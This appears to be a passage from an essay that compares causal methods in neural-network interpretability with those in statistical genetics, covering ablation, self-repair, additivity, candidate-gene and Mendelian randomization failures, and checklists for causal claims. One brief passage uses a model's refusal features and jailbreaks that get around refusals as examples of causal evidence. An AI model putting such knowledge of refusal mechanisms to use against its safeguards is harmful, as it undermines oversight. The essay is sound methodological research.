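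Researchers are free to intervene on neurons, but they also have to choose a replacement value for each neuron they change. Geneticists don't face this choice with natural variants, because each variant already has an alternative, the other allele. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

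The population methods are still useful where experiments are difficult. A screen in a dish can show which genes are affected by suppressing another gene, but not whether suppressing it would prevent heart disease forty years later, so geneticists use both kinds of evidence. Interpretability researchers face a similar limit when they can vary only a commercial model's prompts and can't see or change its activations.

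### Backups and compensation

Fine-mapping, Mendelian randomization and one-at-a-time screens become harder to interpret when effects aren't additive. The table shows four ways a network could use two components, A and B. Each number is the drop in a behaviour score after removing one or both components.

| How the network uses A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect divided by sum |
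|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Needs either one | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite value |
| Works almost as well with one | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the third row, A and B are backups for each other, and a screen that removes components one at a time would miss both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes. If B is instead inactive until A is gone, a screen would find A but could find B only by removing A first.

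Language models compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact often made another contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models. It occurred on the general text the models were trained on as well as in specially designed tasks, but it was imperfect and noisy.

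Some of this apparent repair may occur because removing a head also stops a later head from opposing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that certain heads already oppose others in the undamaged model. Suppose one head raises the score of the right answer by 3, and a later head responds by lowering it by 1. Removing the first head also removes that response, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later head seems to have repaired a third of the damage, but it has only stopped lowering the score. The paper identified seven heads that oppose others in this way on the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

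Mueller points out that if A affects B and B affects the output, A may still have no effect on the output, because it can also trigger something that cancels B's contribution. In Pythia-70M, researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the circuit they found contained nothing leading to it. Mueller looked for features that affected this feature rather than the output, and found a chain that started with detectors for individual numbers. A researcher who tests for vertical pleiotropy should therefore measure each link as well as the overall effect.

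Genes, like network components, can have backups. Some cells survive the loss of either of two genes but die if they lose both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer at the same time, and relates such redundancy to degeneracy, the biological term for different structures that perform the same function.

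Researchers can also find backups without testing every combination. At Kendiukhov's speed, testing all 8.3 million pairs of those 4,065 features would take about four years. Mueller suggests switching components on where they are normally off, as well as removing them. If A and B are both off, switching on either one restores the behaviour.

Random combinations of the kind Ma and colleagues used would also work. If A and B are perfect backups and each is present half of the time, removing A has no effect when B is present and a full effect when B is absent. The average is half the full effect, which is easy to detect. This approach has limits, because with five interchangeable components the average effect of removing each one falls to 1/16 of the full effect.

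### How well do effects add up?

Ma and colleagues used their random combinations to measure additivity directly. For each prompt, they fitted a model that gives each of the 16 features one fixed effect and sums the effects of the features present. They fitted it on 256 combinations and tested it on the other 128. The tasks included copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject.

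In the main comparison, which covered six tasks in three language models, the additive model explained about 92% to 98% of the variation in the output. It would explain only 67% if the output depended entirely on two features that were perfect backups for each other, or on two that were both necessary. These results suggest that interactions among the most active features have little effect on the output.

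Effects were generally less additive when the researchers intervened in earlier layers, where more processing remains. On the copying task in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1 8B, where the share rose from 20% at the earliest layer tested to 26% at the latest.

Ma and colleagues also compared the learned features with random rotations, which describe the same 16-dimensional space using different directions. The learned features had more additive effects in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% for the rotations. This is some evidence that learned features are better units of analysis than arbitrary directions, even if a different seed would produce a different list.

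Steering was much less additive than removing features. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. Adding directions may move the model further from its normal activations than removing features does. Each direction also acts on activations that earlier ones have already changed.

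Kendiukhov measured additivity in Geneformer by dividing the effect of ablating several features together by the sum of their separate effects. This ratio, which is 1.0 for a single feature by definition, fell to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov tested only eight triples, seven of them with features from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only seven were larger.

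Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved. But redundancy would produce ratios above 1, as in the last row of the ablation table. Ratios below 1 are more likely when later features depend on several earlier ones at once, or when a later feature has already fallen to zero and can't fall further.

The ratios may also depend on how Kendiukhov measured the effects. The screen used Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by its spread. Suppose the ratios also used it, with the spread measured across cells. If three features had equal effects that varied independently between cells and added up perfectly, ablating all three would triple the average change but multiply the spread by only √3. The ratio would then be 1/√3, or 0.58, and for pairs it would be 0.71. Both are close to the reported values, so the ratios are weak evidence of any interaction.

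Additive models have done well in genetics. A 2022 study of height found 12,111 associated SNPs and reported that they account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Twin studies attribute about 80% of the variation to genes, but rare variants that the 2022 study left out may explain much of the gap.

Additive models can succeed even when genes interact. Suppose a trait requires two alleles, each carried by 90% of people independently of the other. An additive model would still explain 95% of the variation, because most people who lack the trait are missing only one allele. Ma and colleagues kept each feature half of the time, and at that frequency the same model would explain only 67%. Their experiment is therefore a harder test of additivity than most population data.

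Common variants also tend to have small effects, and small changes are more likely to combine additively. Ma and colleagues likewise found that removing half of each feature's contribution in a network, rather than all of it, made the effects more additive in eight of the nine cases they tested. Researchers who use additive methods should therefore prefer small interventions to complete ablation where they can.

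Interpretability researchers can also include interactions between features once they have a short list of candidates. Sixteen features form only 120 pairs, and including them improved Ma and colleagues' predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task. With 32,768 features, there would be 537 million pairs, so researchers would have to fine-map first, which might discard a feature that matters only in combination with another.

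The poor result for steering matters less for the instrument design, which applies each intervention by itself, than for anyone who hopes to fix several behaviours at once by adding a separate steering vector for each.

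## What misuse in genetics warns against

Geneticists have twice produced thousands of papers that other geneticists later judged unreliable. The first wave linked individual genes to psychiatric disorders, and the second used Mendelian randomization on whatever data were public. The statistical methods were sound when certain assumptions held, but researchers often didn't check whether they did.

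### Candidate genes

Before genome-wide studies became affordable, researchers could test only a few variants at a time, so they chose genes that seemed biologically relevant. For depression, they favoured the serotonin transporter gene, because many thought that serotonin was involved in the disorder. The gene contains a stretch of repeated DNA, 5-HTTLPR, which has a short and a long version and is easy to measure.

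Early studies found promising associations, but attempts to replicate them had mixed results. Many researchers responded by making the hypothesis more complicated. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version of the serotonin transporter gene, and by 2018 that paper had over 8,000 citations. Others looked for different variants in the same genes. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013. Meta-analyses covered 26 of them and found significant results for seven.

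*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* reports a much larger test from 2019. The researchers identified 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten articles on depression, registered their analysis plan in advance, and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most-studied variant against up to eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. They also tested whether adversity, such as childhood abuse, changed the variants' effects.

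The researchers set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Only one variant passed it, in the gene COMT and for one measure of depression. With about 120 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results on average. None of the 512 tests for interactions with adversity passed. In tests that did not consider adversity, the smallest p-value for 5-HTTLPR on any measure of depression was 0.138. In whole-gene analyses, DRD2 was associated with depression in one dataset but not in the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

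Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The researchers simulated data in which they replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records with coin tosses. Even then, a study of this size would almost always have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people has an even chance of finding. Variants from a GWAS did better than the candidate genes. Of the 16 strongest in one dataset, three passed the same threshold in the other. The researchers had expected two to seven, given the variants' small effects.

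Small samples and selective publication probably explain most of the false positives. A review of 103 studies of interactions between genes and environment, published from 2000 to 2009, found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest variant in a large GWAS of depression multiplies the odds of depression by only 1.044, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. In the review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. The replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that succeeded.

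A learned feature labelled "deception" is much like a candidate gene. The label is a reason to test the feature, but a change in behaviour after ablating it means little until researchers know how often ablating other features has the same effect.

### Mass-produced Mendelian randomization

GWASs largely solved the problem of small samples, but their public results made it easy to produce a different kind of weak study. MR needs only two tables of summary statistics, and free software can fetch them and run the standard analyses once the user chooses a suspected cause and an outcome.

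In *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) found about 16,000 papers that mentioned MR in the title or abstract by mid-2025. They inspected about a hundred of the most recent and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality. Annual users of MR-Base, a platform Hemani helped build, rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Searches per user also rose sharply, which suggests that some people try many pairs of traits until one gives a significant result.

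Most of the growth came from authors in China, where hospitals and universities often expect staff to publish in international journals. Hemani and colleagues also blame paper mills, companies that sell papers to researchers under pressure to publish. They add that careful researchers in China may be the biggest victims, because reviewers may dismiss their work without reading it.

*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Woolf et al., 2024, *BMC Medicine*) describes five pitfalls. One is asking a question that MR can't answer. If a GWAS in a Western country found variants associated with using chopsticks, they would probably reflect ancestry or social background, not biology that affects the choice of cutlery. Similarly, the UK Biobank estimates people's exposure to air pollution from their home addresses, so variants that seem to predict exposure probably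 reflect social status.

Researchers also choose poor instruments when they rely on statistical significance alone. Some variants that predict levels of gut bacteria are in highly pleiotropic regions such as ABO, so they could influence a disease by several routes. Variants in UGT1A1 are more plausible instruments for bilirubin, a substance in the blood, because the gene codes for an enzyme that regulates bilirubin production.

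A third pitfall is skipping checks on the result, or emphasising only the checks that give significant results. No single check is enough. MR-Egger, for example, replaces the exclusion restriction with another assumption that may also fail.

Even with valid instruments, researchers can misidentify the cause. If variants that increase the mass of the left leg were associated with a disease, the real cause would more likely be body fat or muscle in general. The mistake is harder to spot with caffeine. People with variants that speed up its breakdown drink more coffee but have less caffeine in their blood, so an MR study using these variants could reach opposite conclusions about caffeine depending on whether it measured coffee drinking or blood levels.

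The last pitfall is ignoring what other research has already shown. *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* points out that there is no reason to use MR to test whether premature menopause causes osteoporosis, because nobody doubts that it does.

Leading journals also published weak studies that used new MR methods for non-linear effects, and clinical guidelines incorporated the results. Other researchers then found important flaws in the methods, and the original papers were retracted, as Hemani and colleagues report.

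### What the guidelines require

MR researchers responded with guidelines. Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*, explain a checklist of 20 items that grew out of a 2019 workshop of methodologists, MR users and journal editors. Among other things, researchers should:

- state the three instrument assumptions explicitly, along with those behind any additional analyses
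- explain how they assessed the assumptions, and report what they found
- report analyses that show how far the result depends on the assumptions
- discuss the direction and size of possible biases
- discuss whether a genetic change in the suspected cause is equivalent to a change from some other source
- say whether they registered the analysis in advance, and where readers can find the data and code

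STROBE-MR covers how to report an analysis but not which analysis to do. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2023) covers that choice. The guidelines describe the choice of variants as the most important decision and recommend specifying the main analyses, to limit multiple testing. They also list what each method assumes and where it fails. MR-PRESSO, for example, has a very high false positive rate when several instruments are invalid.

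Burgess, Woolf and colleagues warn that a Mendelian randomization study can complete all 20 items of the STROBE-MR reporting checklist and still be "completely useless".

### Validation scores in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have no widely adopted equivalent of STROBE-MR. Lin and Liu found no paper with a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. They reported in May 2026 that papers usually offer a validation score instead, such as faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's performance a circuit reproduces.

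A good score doesn't show that the assumptions hold. A patch can change the output through a dormant pathway, and you can't tell this from the size of the change. An ablation may have no effect because the network spreads a concept over many components, not because it lacks the concept.

Lin and Liu coded ten papers in full. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three partly did so. The other two mainly criticised existing methods. Six of the ten discussed their assumptions to some extent. None included a direct test that could have falsified an assumption, though three partly analysed how much their results depended on one.

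Lin and Liu deliberately chose the ten papers, and only one person coded them, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. Two people coded the second sample of 30 papers from little more than the abstracts, and their agreement was low on some questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation score for them. The number of papers that made this substitution was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

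Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement about assumptions strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to identify. But the disagreement may instead have come from vague coding rules, or from abstracts that didn't contain the answer.

Geneticists have also failed to state their assumptions. *Reporting methodological issues of the mendelian randomization studies* cites a review of Mendelian randomization (MR) studies of cancer in which 52% did not mention the three core assumptions. But every standard MR study makes the same three assumptions, so reviewers know what to look for. Interpretability researchers use several methods, and each would need its own list of assumptions.

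### Two proposals for causal claims

Lin and Liu propose that authors of interpretability papers should:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
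5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The rule comes from econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Lin and Liu want to adopt this practice, but not instrumental variables or any particular theory of causation.

Lin and Liu apply the rule to the GPT-2 circuit for the names task. Under the rule, the original paper would have had to state that the circuit includes every pathway that matters for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The first two need testing, given the evidence on backup heads and dormant pathways.

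In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed matching each claim to one of three levels of causal evidence, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the first level, a feature correlates with refusal. At the second, changing the feature changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. Evidence at this level doesn't show that the feature is the only mechanism, or that the same change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The third level concerns individual cases, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

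Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence supports. For example, a sparse autoencoder's features describe activations, so they provide only first-level evidence, but researchers may present them as the model's own concepts.

These levels would expose a correlation presented as a mechanism, but not a patch that works through a dormant pathway, because patching already counts as second-level evidence. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to specify which other explanations fit the same evidence, which is close to what Lin and Liu want.

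*Mechanistic Validity*, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, is more demanding. It covers five types of validity, including whether the measurements are reliable and whether the result holds under other conditions. A claim is only as strong as its least supported type of validity.

### A checklist for claims about components

Failures in genetics suggest a more specific checklist for papers that claim a component causes a behaviour. Nobody has tested this proposed checklist.

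1. Explain the choice of component, and run the same test on a random sample of similar ones. The candidate genes for depression did no better than other genes.
2. Report the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, and repeat the result on new prompts. Candidate-gene studies typically had hundreds of participants when they needed tens of thousands.
3. List every component, behaviour and set of prompts that the researchers tried. New candidate-gene findings were significant far more often than replications, probably because many negative results went unpublished.
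4. Measure what the intervention changed in more than one way. In the caffeine example, coffee drinking and blood levels move in opposite directions.
5. Name other routes by which the intervention could affect the behaviour, and test the most likely one. Variants near ABO are poor instruments for gut bacteria because they affect so many other traits.
6. Name any correlated components that could explain the result instead. Fine-mapping has given variants high probabilities that collapsed when researchers added more data.
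7. Try any new method on one case with a known effect and another with no effect. *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers* (2024) recommends such controls for MR, where flawed non-linear methods influenced clinical guidelines.
8. Limit the claim to the model, prompts and intervention that the researchers tested. Burgess, Woolf and colleagues object to MR papers that jump from an association with genetic predictors of a trait to the claim that the trait causes a disease.

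Most of these items require only extra runs of the model. Suppose a researcher ablates one learned feature on 500 prompts and the refusal rate falls by ten percentage points. For item 1, the researcher could ablate 100 random features that are about as active on the same prompts. If eight of them lower refusal by at least as much, the p-value is (8 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.09, and the original feature's effect isn't unusual enough to support a claim about that feature in particular.

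### Would a checklist help?

Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that sections on assumptions could become a ritual, with authors copying standard phrases. Evidence from medicine partly supports this worry.

STROBE-MR did not fix the MR literature by itself. Four years after its publication, Hemani and colleagues still listed failure to use it among the common faults of recent papers. Limited searches found no study that compares MR papers before and after STROBE-MR. *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies*, an earlier review of 87 studies that used MR-Base, found that most were poorly reported. *Reporting methodological issues of the mendelian randomization studies*, which covers papers up to 2020, found no significant difference in quality between those from before 2017 and later ones (p = 0.746), so reporting had not clearly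 improved as the method matured.

Gentle reminders have also had disappointing results. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials, with 421 manuscripts in total, in which asking reviewers to check specific items did not make the published articles more complete. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested templates that built guideline items into the writing process and found no reliable evidence of a benefit (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

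Firmer requirements may improve reporting more. *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals* cites a study in which reporting improved after a journal required section headings that matched the items in CONSORT, a guideline for randomised trials. *Family medicine journals’ endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* cites a comparison of four leading medical journals in the 1990s. The quality of trial reports improved more in the three that adopted CONSORT than in the one that did not, though with only four journals the difference could have other causes. A systematic review cited in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* found the evidence on journals' endorsement of guidelines inconclusive.

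*PLOS One*, which received nearly 1,800 MR submissions in 2024, went further. In April of that year, its staff began requiring a completed STROBE-MR checklist and confirmation of the findings in a second dataset. They reject noncompliant papers before an academic editor sees them. *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* (Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden, 2025) reports that acceptances fell and that staff soon issued nearly all rejections. Pruller and colleagues, who work for the journal's publisher, don't compare the quality of papers published before and after the change. The staff also introduced several requirements at once, so the checklist's own effect is unknown.

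The *European Journal of Epidemiology* now also refuses to review MR papers without the checklist. Hemani and colleagues admit authors can game it, but say that comparing the completed checklist with the paper often reveals serious problems. A checklist may therefore be more useful to reviewers than to authors, if someone checks the answers.

Interpretability conferences could apply this by requiring a few items that involve an experiment, along with the code to repeat it. Researchers can easily write that no other pathway matters without testing it, but a reviewer can rerun a comparison with 100 random features. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the question makes sense. Hemani and colleagues warn that language models can already produce entire papers from public data with little expertise from the user. Public models and autoencoders make this possible in interpretability too.
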